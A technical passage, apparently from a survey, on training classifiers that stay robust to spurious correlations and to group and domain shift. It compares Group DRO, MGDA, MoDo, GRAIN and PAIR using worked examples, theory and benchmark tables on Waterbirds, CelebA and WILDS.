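| Random | 0.527 | 69.3% |
| $S$ | 0.527 | 69.4% |
| Class and $S$ | 0.527 | 69.9% |
| Class and $A$ | 0.113 | 77.9% |
| Whether $A$ agrees with the class | 0.113 | 77.2% |
| Class, $A$ and $S$ | 0 | 79.2% |

Training on the $S$ groups did not help the worse-off $S$ group, but training on groups based on class and $A$ raised its accuracy by more than 7 points. Kim's grouping for a single attribute, shown in the sixth row, does no better than the usual class-by-attribute groups. This fits the finding that the new grouping does not help Group DRO on MultiCelebA.

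The middle column measures how close reweighting the groups can bring the training data to the balanced test data. Weights can change the proportions of the groups, but not the mixture inside each group. If $A$ agrees with the class equally often whatever the weights, reweighting cannot remove the correlation. Across groupings, lower divergence was associated with better test performance, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. (The printed values use the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from the printed formula, but the error bound that motivates the measure holds in both directions.) Calculating the divergence requires already knowing the spurious attribute and the test distribution, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one.

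Multi-objective methods have the same limit, because their updates are also weighted sums of group gradients. Suppose that in the two-group example, the majority makes up 95% of the examples with one value of $S$ and 80% of those with the other. The gradients of the two $S$ groups are then $(-1,-1.85)$ and $(-1,-1.4)$. They do not conflict, and MGDA puts all the weight on the second. MGDA's step, $(1,1.4)$, lowers the loss of both $S$ groups but raises the true minority's loss at a rate of 0.4, which can happen because common descent is guaranteed only for the defined groups.

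Alloula and colleagues further split each class-by-$A$ group in two at random and found no significant change in performance. In practice, though, finer groups soon become too small, especially with several shortcuts. Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, each agreeing with the class 95% of the time, to 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The expected number of training images in which all four conflict with the class is $8{,}000\times0.05^4$, or 0.05. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 34.4%, compared with about 71% for training on images with all four shortcuts randomised.

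### Wrong labels

Alloula and colleagues found that performance declined when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, though it was still better than with average-loss training. The tolerance probably depends on how rare the minority is. Conflicting examples made up 12.5% of their data, but they make up only 5% in the two-group example. If a random 10% of the examples there get the wrong group label, the recorded minority contains 9.5% of the data from the true majority and 4.5% from the true minority, so only 32% of it is genuine. Its gradient is $(-1,-1.04)$, which no longer conflicts with the majority's, and MGDA's step slightly raises the true minority's loss. With a 12.5% minority and the same error rate, MGDA's step would still lower the true minority's loss, at a rate of 0.69.

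Errors in class labels also put examples in the wrong group, and the standard benchmarks contain some. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds includes mislabelled birds, and proposes a harder test that corrupts up to 60% of the class labels in minority groups and none in the others. On CelebA, *SpurLens* (2025) reports that a general vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, classifies over 96% of blond men correctly without training on the task. Where the model disagrees with the labels, the hair colour is often unclear even to people. Differences of a few points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA may therefore partly reflect how well a classifier reproduces arbitrary labels.

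Clean labels may be needed for only a small part of the data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small group-labelled set to choose weights for the remaining examples. Almost all minority examples with wrong class labels got weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the held-out class labels were wrong.

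### Inferring the groups

Labelling every spurious attribute is expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest replacing some of the labels with a model's guesses. These guesses are most often based on the model's mistakes. If a network trained on average loss relies mostly on a spurious correlation, the examples it gets wrong should mostly be minority examples.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how well this should do. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples in which the spurious attribute agrees with the class, and $\epsilon$ the chance that the model's prediction departs from the attribute. The minority's share of the mistakes is

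$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$ this is 72%, compared with 5% of all examples. With $\epsilon=0.1$ it falls to 32%, which is also the figure for 10% random errors in the group labels, because the calculation is the same. Their method repeatedly splits each class into examples that the network gets right and examples that it gets wrong, and gives each part its own output. The "wrong" branches contained 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men.

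Timing also matters when a network's mistakes are used to find minority examples, because a network that has memorised its training set makes no mistakes on it. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead applies a fixed perturbation to the images after training has converged. Predictions change far more often on minority examples than on majority ones, because the network has memorised the minority examples individually instead of fitting them with a shared rule. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without any group labels, compared with 85.8% when true group labels were used.

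In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) weight examples using the model's uncertainty as well as its mistakes. In their formula, a correctly classified example has weight 1, and a misclassified one has a weight equal to the model's uncertainty, which is at most 1. Confident mistakes therefore get the least weight, which seems odd because a strong shortcut tends to produce confident mistakes.

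Inferred labels can be inaccurate. Delzer and Bender inferred labels with SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that influence a prediction. The labels were accurate when the spurious attribute was a brighter background, but in other datasets as few as 20% were correct for some minority groups.

Groups are harder to identify when there are several shortcuts, because the strongest one causes most of the mistakes. On MultiCelebA, average-loss training misclassified 42% of test portraits in which only gender conflicted with the class, but 11% of those in which only age did. A group built from mistakes would therefore contain many gender conflicts and miss most age conflicts. One remedy is to look for shortcuts in rounds. Alavi used a language model to suggest shortcuts from captions of the images that a network got wrong. In one run on a watermarked version of Waterbirds, this method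 identified the watermark only after training had removed the background shortcut. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead combines groupings from several networks' representations, since a shortcut that is hard to see in one may be clearer in another.

Editing the images avoids the need to assign every example to a group. *BiasEdit* (2026) detects likely biases and edits them out. On a version of CelebA where gender and age both correlate with smiling, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 63.4% and left average accuracy almost unchanged at 96.5%. The results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. When Alavi swapped backgrounds and objects using the same tools that had created UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO. With edits from an image generator, it was 72.0%. Across the datasets where the true background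 was known, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background.

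## Small groups: noisy gradients and memorised examples

The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and datasets with more spurious attributes have more groups of that size. A small group gives only a noisy estimate of its gradient, and a large network can memorise every example in it.

### How noise biases the update

Training usually estimates gradients from small random batches. These estimates are right on average, but MGDA's update is biased because the noise affects both the gradients and the weights that combine them.

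In the two-group example, suppose the estimate of the minority's gradient is $(-1,3)$ half the time and $(-1,-1)$ the other half, which averages to the true gradient, $(-1,1)$. The majority has plenty of data, so we take its estimate to be exact, at $(-1,-2)$. In the first case MGDA steps along $(1,0)$, as it would without noise. In the second case the gradients no longer appear to conflict, so MGDA puts all the weight on the shorter one and steps along $(1,1)$. The average step is $(1,0.5)$, which lowers the minority's loss at a rate of 0.5 and the majority's at a rate of 2. Without noise, both would fall at a rate of 1.

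Larger batches reduce the error. If the second entry had a standard deviation of 8 across minority examples, an average over 16 examples would have the error of 2 used above. With 256 examples, the error would be 0.5, and MGDA would step along $(1,0)$ in both cases.

A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of batches contain none. Sampling every group equally often raises the average to 32, but they are always drawn from the same 56 photographs, so each one appears about four times in every seven batches. Even the gradient over all 56 only estimates the gradient for waterbirds on land in general. With the same standard deviation of 8, its error would be 1.07, slightly more than the entry it estimates.

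### Double sampling

Chen, Ying and colleagues, in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, reduce the bias by using independent batches. Their method, MoDo, adjusts the weights gradually:

1. Compute the group gradients on two independent batches. Combine the gradients from one batch using the current weights, and take the inner product of the result with each group's gradient from the other.
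2. Use these inner products to take a step of size $\gamma$ on the weights, in the direction that shortens the combined gradient. Then adjust the weights so that none is negative and they sum to one.
3. Draw a third batch and update the model with the new weights.

The first step needs two batches because noise makes a gradient look longer than it is. The minority's true gradient has a squared length of 2, but the two estimates have squared lengths of 10 and 2, which average 6. A method that adjusted its weights gradually from single batches would settle on a minority weight of 0.46 instead of 0.67, so the noisier group would lose influence. The inner product of two independent estimates averages 2, the correct value. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual implementation of CAGrad also has this single-batch bias and could correct it the same way.

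The third batch keeps the noise in the weights separate from the noise in the gradients they multiply. In the example, if MGDA computed its weights on one batch and applied them to the gradients from another, the average step would be $(1,-0.1)$, much closer to the correct $(1,0)$.

### Optimisation, generalisation and conflict avoidance

Removing the bias does not guarantee good results on new data. Chen and colleagues measure how far a model is from Pareto stationarity by the length of the shortest combined gradient. Its length on the training set is the optimisation error, and the generalisation error is the difference between its length on new data and its length on the training set. They also measure how far each update is from MGDA's exact direction.

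The step size $\gamma$ affects all this. With $\gamma=0$ the weights stay fixed, while a large $\gamma$ makes MoDo behave like MGDA. For non-convex losses, a model step size of $\alpha$, $T$ training steps and $n$ examples, they prove bounds of the following order:

| Quantity | Order of the bound |
|---|---|
| Optimisation error | $1/\sqrt{\alpha T}+\sqrt{\alpha}+\sqrt{\gamma}$ |
| Generalisation error | $\sqrt{T/n}$ |
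| Squared distance from MGDA's direction | $1/(\gamma T)+\sqrt{\alpha/\gamma}+\gamma$ |

Longer training reduces the optimisation error but allows more overfitting. Following MGDA's direction closely requires $\gamma$ to be large relative to $\alpha$, which raises the optimisation error. With the best settings, the bound on the total error shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. If the updates must also approach MGDA's direction, the bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/10}$, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much.

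These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that avoiding conflict makes actual error worse. But in an experiment on handwritten digits with three loss functions as the objectives, a larger $\gamma$ raised test error while bringing the updates closer to MGDA's. On Office-31, a set of object pictures from three sources, MGDA reached 79.5% accuracy on the Amazon images, compared with 84.6% for fixed weights and 85.1% for MoDo. MGDA was slightly better than both on the other two sources. MoDo's average advantage over fixed weights was too small to distinguish from chance.

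The theory is less reassuring for small groups. It allows every example to contribute to every objective, but a group's loss depends only on its own examples. To fit the theory, the loss for waterbirds on land would have to weight each of the group's 56 images by about 86 and every other image by zero. This could raise the bound on the gradients, and therefore the bound on the generalisation error, by the same factor.

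### Convergence results from July 2026

Two papers from July 2026 study a simpler method, which recomputes MGDA's weights from each new batch and increases the batch size in proportion to the number of steps.

MGDA is hard to analyse here because a small error in the gradients can cause a much larger change in its direction. In an example equivalent to one from Huang and Chen, the gradients are $(0.99,0.0995)$ and $(1,0)$, and their shortest combination is the first gradient. Adding 0.01 to that gradient's first entry makes the second gradient the shortest combination, so the result moves by 0.1. This sensitivity occurs when the gradients are nearly identical. Either direction then lowers both losses, so the sensitivity may do little harm in practice. Huang and Chen's method, MoRe, switches to fixed weights in such cases. When two groups conflict, it switches only if both gradients are short.

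In *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, Chen (2026) uses the length of the shortest combination of gradients, which cannot change by more than the gradients do, instead of comparing directions. After $T$ steps, the expected squared length is at most of order $1/T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the previous bound for this method was of order $T^{-1/4}$. ChatGPT 5.4 produced the proof strategy when Chen asked it to solve a graduate homework assignment, and Chen then checked and reorganised the argument. One of the six student submissions that Chen examined was written with Gemini Pro and proved the same rate in the same way. Huang and Chen prove a $1/T$ rate for MoRe.

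Part of the improvement comes from the growing batches. If the batch grows by one example per step, $T$ steps require about $T^2/2$ example gradients, so the squared length shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of gradients computed. Chen proves the same rate per gradient for a version of MoCo, which keeps the batch size fixed and uses a running average of each objective's gradient. A variant that corrects this average as the parameters move improves the exponent from $-1/2$ to $-2/3$. On Waterbirds, a batch that grew by one image per step would reach the size of the training set after 4,795 steps, or 2,398 passes through the data.

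The guarantee for growing batches applies to a randomly chosen training step, not the last one. It covers only Pareto stationarity on the training set, which training on the average loss can also reach.

Nor does removing noise reliably improve accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' comparison on MultiCelebA, MoCo did worse than plain MGDA. On the Office-Home pictures, Huang and Chen report how far each method's accuracy fell, on average, below that of networks trained separately for each style:

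| Method | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| MGDA with exact gradients | 7.4% |
| Fixed weights | 4.6% |
| MGDA with batch gradients | 4.4% |
| MoDo | 2.2% |
| MoRe with growing batches | 1.9% |

MGDA did worse with exact gradients than with noisy ones, so noise cannot be the main reason for its low accuracy there.

### Random groups within a batch

*GRAIN* (Bui, Yao and Wang, 2026) applies MGDA's rule to groups that need not be meaningful. By default, it splits each batch at random into a few groups and steps along the shortest combination of their gradients instead of the mean. It can also combine the gradients of consecutive batches this way. The aim is to make training depend less on the random seed, which determines, for example, the order of the data.

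The table gives accuracy over ten seeds, with standard deviations. PubMedQA contains medical questions, and the task in RTE is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the CIFAR-100 photographs, some classes have 100 times as many training images as others.

| Task and network | Ordinary training | PCGrad on the same groups | GRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, Mistral-7B | 46.1 ± 19.0% | 69.9 ± 1.1% | 67.6 ± 0.6% |
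| RTE, RoBERTa-large | 76.2 ± 15.4% | 81.1 ± 10.1% | 82.6 ± 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 56.7 ± 1.6% | 50.0 ± 1.2% | 60.2 ± 0.4% |

GRAIN was the only method tested that had no failed runs. Its gains were smaller where ordinary training was already stable. For smaller image networks on imbalanced or mislabelled data, it improved accuracy in 29 of 32 settings, mostly by less than two points.

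Bui and colleagues also prove that the bound on how much the loss can vary between seeds is tighter for GRAIN than for ordinary training. It is tighter because the shortest combination is shorter than the mean gradient. Lowering the learning rate would also tighten the bound.

These results do not show that GRAIN protects minority groups, because the scores are overall accuracies and splitting a batch at random mostly hides any conflict between the real groups. Suppose a batch from the two-group example has 19 majority examples and one minority example, and GRAIN splits it at random into two groups of ten. The gradients of these groups are $(-1,-2)$ and $(-1,-1.7)$, so GRAIN steps along $(1,1.7)$. This raises the minority's loss at a rate of 0.7, only slightly less than the 0.85 under ordinary training.

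If each example were its own group, the same rule would find the direction $(1,0)$ without group labels. Bui and colleagues expect finer splits to work better, but their sensitivity analysis covers at most four groups. On PubMedQA with Qwen2-7B, accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary training, 71.8% with two groups and 73.6% with four. Combining two consecutive batches raised the four-group accuracy to 74.2%, but combining four batches left results four to five points below ordinary training. Very fine splits could also bring back MGDA's problem with short gradients, since the rule would favour examples that the network already fits.

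### The cost of many groups

GRAIN needs about as much computation as ordinary training because the groups' backward passes together cover each batch only once. MoDo needs about three times as much because it uses three batches per step.

Memory use grows faster. The figures in the table are for a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million parameters, four bytes per number and batches of 128 images divided equally among the groups. The last row is for two classes and ten binary attributes.

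| Groups | Memory for the gradients | Inner products | Images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 GB | 10 | 32 |
| 8 | 0.8 GB | 36 | 16 |
| 40 | 3.8 GB | 820 | 3 |
| 2,048 | 193 GB | 2.1 million | 0.06 |

With 40 groups, the memory is still manageable, but each group's gradient is very noisy because it comes from only three images. Keeping 32 images per group would require batches of 1,280.

For a network with seven billion parameters, a full gradient takes 28 GB of memory. Bui and colleagues spread the memory over several graphics processors by treating the gradient from each processor as the gradient of one group. This is convenient for random groups, but with real groups each processor would have to receive images from a single group.

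### When every training loss reaches zero

Showing the network the same 56 photographs more often reduces noise in the updates but also makes them easier to memorise. Once a large network fits every training example, the loss is near zero in every group, so the group weights have no differences left to balance. But many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and some work much better than others on new images.

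For example, suppose a linear model should give every waterbird a score of 1, and a negative score means "landbird". The model has a weight for the bird, one for the background and one for a chance detail, such as a branch that appears in one training photograph. The features are:

| Photograph | Bird | Background | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, waterbird on water | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Training, waterbird on land | 1 | −2 | 4 |
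| New, waterbird on land | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The weights $(1,0,0)$ give all three photographs the right score. But gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, ends at $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$. These weights also fit both training photographs exactly, but they give the new waterbird on land a score of −1/3, because the model has used the background and memorised the exception.

Reweighting the two photographs changes the path training takes but not this result. Each training step adds multiples of their feature vectors to the model's weights, and only one set of weights reachable in this way fits both photographs.

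In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study methods that step along a weighted sum of the example gradients, such as Group DRO, even if the weights change at every step. They prove that if such a method brings the training loss to zero, the model ends at the same point as average-loss training from the same start. The proof covers linear models trained on squared error, with linearly independent inputs. They checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where average-loss training, reweighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

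Two related results cover other models:

- **Very wide networks with squared error.** The predictions end up almost the same as those of average-loss training if each example's weight settles at a positive value.
- **Linear classifiers with logistic loss.** The parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. This requires the training loss to reach zero, the direction to converge and every example's weight to stay above some positive number.

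The theory of wide networks assumes that the network stays close to a linear approximation throughout training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently. Still, the theory is consistent with the original CelebA results, where Group DRO with standard settings did no better than average-loss training.

### Whether the result covers MGDA

MGDA's step is a weighted sum of group gradients, and each group gradient is an average of example gradients, so MGDA belongs to the class that Zhai and colleagues define. Whether it meets the conditions of the theorems depends on the problem.

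In the three-photograph example, the two training losses are equal when the model's weights are all zero. MGDA lowers them by equal amounts, so with small steps they reach zero together. The theorem applies, and MGDA ends at $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$ like the other methods.

Suppose training starts instead at $(0.125,0.1875,0.0625)$, where the waterbird on water has a score of 0.5 and the one on land has a score of 0. Their losses, defined as half the squared error, are 0.125 and 0.5. Average-loss training still ends at $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$. MGDA lowers the first loss to zero but leaves the second at 0.375, so the theorem no longer applies. But the new waterbird on land gets a score of −0.48, which is worse than −1/3. MGDA avoids the average-loss solution only because it fails to fit the minority example. The minority's weight also approaches zero in this run, which violates the condition in the theorem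 for wide networks.

The linear argument holds even if the weights are negative or do not sum to one, so it also applies to PCGrad, CAGrad and UPGrad whenever they bring the training loss to zero. Kim and colleagues attribute MGDA's benefit to the greater weight it gives memorised groups. This explanation can therefore be correct only if training stops before a perfect fit or the network does not follow the linear theory.

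### Why larger networks can do worse

Sagawa and colleagues measured the effect of memorisation by varying model size while giving every group equal total weight. On CelebA they changed the width of a ResNet-10. On Waterbirds they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a fixed network, and varied the number of combinations.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
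|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all the data | 0% | Over 60% for the widest |
| Waterbirds | 90 combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so choosing a model by average accuracy would favour the larger ones. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse on the minority when either the groups were the same size or the spurious feature was much noisier than the core feature.

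Discarding majority examples, unlike downweighting them, means the model no longer has to fit them, so relying on the core feature requires less memorisation. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all the data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023) finds that the tails of the data distribution are important to such results for linear classifiers. This makes sense for a maximum-margin classifier because its boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group is likely to contain more of these than a small one.

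### Weight decay, early stopping and larger margins

Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, can make the group weights matter again, but only if it is strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. For wide networks with squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the final training loss is below $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised average-loss training by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

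The three-photograph example behaves the same way. The table shows its scores when the objective is half the weighted squared error plus half the penalty times the squared length of the parameter vector.

| Penalty | Weight on the land photograph | Training score, water | Training score, land | New waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
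| 1 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Changing the weights makes almost no difference when the penalty is weak. When it is strong, a high weight on the minority corrects the prediction for the new waterbird but lowers the score for the majority photograph to 0.08. The strong penalty does not help if the majority keeps its usual weight.

The effect of early stopping also depends on the group weights. With equal weights, the first step from zero is along $(1,0,2)$, which adds nothing to the background weight, so the new waterbird on land gets a small positive score. The model soon fits most of the minority photograph using the chance detail. The remaining error then comes mainly from the majority photograph, so the background weight grows and the new waterbird's score falls below zero. If the majority photograph has 95% of the group weight, the first step is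 along $(1,1.8,0.2)$ and the score is negative from the start. Stopping early can therefore preserve the benefit of reweighting, but someone has to choose when to stop, usually with group-labelled validation data.

The same reasoning applies to Group DRO's adjustment for group size, which adds a larger constant to the losses of smaller groups. When all the training losses are near zero, these constants largely determine the group weights and shift them towards the smallest group. But if the network fits every training example, the linear theory predicts that the adjustment has no effect on the final model. The adjustment's six-point gain on Waterbirds was in networks trained with a strong penalty.

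Another option is to change what the model must fit. Zhai and colleagues recommend requiring larger margins on smaller groups. In the example, raising the target score for the minority photograph from 1 to $t$ gives the new waterbird on land a score of $(t-3)/6$, so any target above 3 classifies it correctly. The model still fits both training targets exactly, and the group weights still don't affect the final model. For classification, Zhai and colleagues note that multiplying the scores by group-specific factors changes the final classifier, but adding constants to them changes only the path of training. They also describe a loss that falls more slowly than cross-entropy as predictions become confident, which lets the example weights influence the final linear classifier. A multi-objective method could use either kind of loss, although MGDA would still slow down once one group was nearly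 fitted.

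## Performance on groups and domains absent from training

Every method so far combines the losses of groups in the training data, and most tests use new examples from the same groups. A deployed classifier may also have to classify examples from groups absent from its training data, such as patients at another hospital.

### Changed proportions and new domains

*Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift between training and test data. A subpopulation shift happens within a domain (a source of data, such as one hospital or country), typically because the proportions of its groups change. In a domain shift, the test data come from a different domain. The Waterbirds test set is an example of subpopulation shift, because it has the same four groups as the training set in different proportions.

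Group DRO's objective guards against changes in the proportions of the training groups, because no mixture of these groups can have a higher loss than the worst group. The bound does not apply to distributions outside these mixtures.

One version of Colored MNIST tests the second kind. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only a digit's shape has a 25% error in every domain. The colour disagrees with the recorded label for 10% of the images in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain, and a classifier that uses only colour has these same error rates. Minimising the worst training error favours colour over shape, since 20% is less than 25%. The colour classifier's error stays between 10% and 20% on any mixture of the two training domains, but it is 90% on the test domain.

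The test domain is a combination of the training domains with weights of −7 and 8, because $-7\times10\%+8\times20\%=90\%$. Group DRO does not allow negative weights. The shape classifier has 25% error in both training domains, so its error stays at 25% under any weights that sum to one. Some methods for new domains therefore penalise differences between the training domains' losses.

With a different choice of groups, the same test domain differs from training only in the proportions of the groups. If one group contains the images whose colour agrees with the label and the other contains the rest, the test domain is 10% the first group and 90% the second. The colour classifier then has a worst-group error of 100%, so Group DRO favours a classifier that uses shape.

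### Results on WILDS

WILDS is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumour tissue in microscope images, and the test images come from a new hospital. FMoW involves classifying land use in satellite images, with test images from later years. PovertyMap involves predicting an area's wealth from satellite images, with tests on both countries seen in training and new ones. Piratla and colleagues ran Common Gradient Descent (CGD), which gives more weight to groups whose gradients also reduce the loss on other groups, on these three datasets and CivilComments. PovertyMap scores are correlations between predicted and actual wealth in the worst group.

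| Test | Average-loss training | Group DRO | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 70.3% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| PovertyMap, new countries | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| PovertyMap, known countries | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| CivilComments, known groups | 56.0% | 70.0% | 69.1% |

On CivilComments, where the test groups also appear in training, CGD and Group DRO both gain at least 13 points over average-loss training. On new domains, CGD roughly matches average-loss training and Group DRO is somewhat worse, although the differences on Camelyon17 are well within the variation between runs (standard deviations of 6 to 8 points). Group DRO is also slightly worse on the PovertyMap countries seen in training, so new domains may not be its only difficulty.

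A network's initialisation can affect performance more than how training weights the groups. For average-loss training on Camelyon17, Jeong and colleagues report 70.8% accuracy for a network trained from scratch and 84.2% for one pretrained on ImageNet.

Phan and colleagues' gain on MetaShift is more encouraging, since the test background is absent from training, but their validation images showed that background.

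### Why common descent can favour a spurious feature

A more basic problem is that multi-objective optimisation of the training losses may not stop a model from relying on a spurious feature that helps in every training domain but fails in a new one, because such a feature causes no conflict between the training losses.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with two features that, like the label, are either $+1$ or $-1$. The stable feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. The spurious feature disagrees 11% of the time in domain A and 40% in domain B. The table adds a new domain where the spurious feature disagrees 90% of the time, and gives the losses (half the mean squared error) of several linear models.

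| Model | Weights (stable, spurious) | Domain A | Domain B | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | (0.72, 0.21) | 0.136 | 0.187 | 0.276 |
| Lowest worst-domain loss (Group DRO) | (0.79, 0.07) | 0.162 | 0.177 | 0.205 |
| Stable feature only | (0.80, 0) | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

Group DRO relies less on the spurious feature than average-loss training does, but its loss on the new domain, 0.205, still exceeds its worst training loss. At the model that uses only the stable feature, raising the weight on the spurious feature lowers domain A's loss at a rate of 0.28 and domain B's at 0.07. This is a common descent direction, so MGDA would move away from the model that works in the new domain. That model is not Pareto optimal for the two training losses, and no non-negative group weights lead to it.

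### Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization

Chen and colleagues therefore change the objectives. Their method, PAIR, starts from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation of the data on which one classifier is optimal in every domain at once. PAIR has three objectives, however many domains there are:

- **The average loss** over the training domains.
- **The IRMv1 penalty**, a simplified form of the IRM condition. It multiplies all the model's outputs $f$ by a factor $s$ and measures how fast each domain's loss changes at $s=1$:
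$$\sum_e\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\,\ell_e(s f)\Big|_{s=1}\Big)^2.$$
- **The V-REx penalty**, which is the variance of the domains' losses.

The IRMv1 penalty alone is not enough to select the stable model. In the two-feature case, it is zero for that model but also for the weights $(0.625, 0.331)$. Those weights have a lower average loss, 0.169 against 0.180, so training with IRMv1 selects them. Their loss on the new domain is 0.382, worse than for ordinary training. The variance penalty excludes them because their losses on domains A and B differ (0.121 and 0.217). Chen and colleagues prove that, for problems of this form, requiring both penalties to be zero recovers the models that satisfy the original IRM condition. They keep the IRMv1 penalty because the variance gives only a weak signal when the training domains are similar.

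Training works as follows:

1. Train on the average loss alone for a while.
2. Compute the three objectives and their gradients, and multiply each objective by a preference number.
3. Use EPO Search, Mahapatra and Rajan's method, to find a direction that brings the three products closer together.
4. Solve a linear programme for non-negative weights whose combined gradient follows that direction, without raising the objective with the largest product.
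5. Take a step with these weights, and repeat from step 2.

The usual preferences are 1 for the average loss, $10^{10}$ for IRMv1 and $10^{12}$ for V-REx. The products of preference and loss would be equal only if the V-REx variance were a trillionth of the average loss, so in practice these preferences prioritise the penalties and let the average loss rise. To save memory, Chen and colleagues compute the weights from the gradients of the final layer only.

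An unbiased estimate of the IRMv1 penalty is the product of results from two independent batches, an approach MoDo also uses for gradients. This product can be negative, but EPO Search requires non-negative objectives. Chen and colleagues therefore either add a constant to the estimates or multiply the negative ones by a negative number, and they acknowledge that neither fix is rigorous.

The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST and on a modified version with less label noise, averaged over ten runs.

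| Training | Colored MNIST | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| All three objectives, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Best possible | 75% | 90% |

The choice of objectives matters far more here than the multi-objective update. PAIR beats fixed weights by 3.4 and 2.1 points, but V-REx alone comes within a point of PAIR.

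Chen and colleagues also tested PAIR on six WILDS datasets. The two additional ones are iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from new camera locations, and RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from new experimental batches. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every species equally. The Fish method encourages the domains' gradients to agree.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Fish | Fixed weights | PAIR |
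|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 74.3% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 34.6% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| iWildCam | 30.8 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9% | 10.1% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 73.9% | 74.3% | 75.2% |

PAIR has the best average rank of the nine methods in the comparison and beats fixed weights on every dataset. On new domains, it clearly beats average-loss training only on FMoW, by 3.2 points. Its gains on Camelyon17 and PovertyMap are within the noise, and it does worse on iWildCam and RxRx1. Its largest gain by far is on CivilComments, which has no new groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy estimates of the penalties limit PAIR on datasets such as RxRx1.

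### Choosing a model without data from the new domain

Validation data from the training domains cannot show how a model will do elsewhere. In the Colored MNIST example, such data would favour the colour classifier. Chen and colleagues therefore propose PAIR-s, a selection rule that also uses the penalties. It scores each saved model by the preference-weighted sum of its objectives, picks one model from each run, drops the runs with low validation accuracy and chooses among the rest by the same score. (As printed, the algorithm picks the highest score, although lower losses should be better, so the sign is probably a slip.)

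They tested the rule with DomainBed, a benchmark that holds out one domain at a time and tunes every method the same way. On the hardest domain of Colored MNIST, the rule raised IRMv1's accuracy from 9.9% to 24.2% and Group DRO's from 9.9% to 13.0%. Both improved accuracies are still far below the 50% that guessing would give. The rule raised worst-domain accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and by 0 to 3.1 points on TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photographs.

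The 9.9% is far below the 67.3% that the same IRMv1 penalty reached in the earlier Colored MNIST comparison. The two experiments differ in several ways, but model selection probably explains much of the gap.

### Making the domains' gradients agree

PCGrad and CGD take the gradients at the current parameters as given and decide how to combine them. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduces Fish, which instead steers the parameters towards places where the gradients agree. It rewards large inner products between the domains' gradients:

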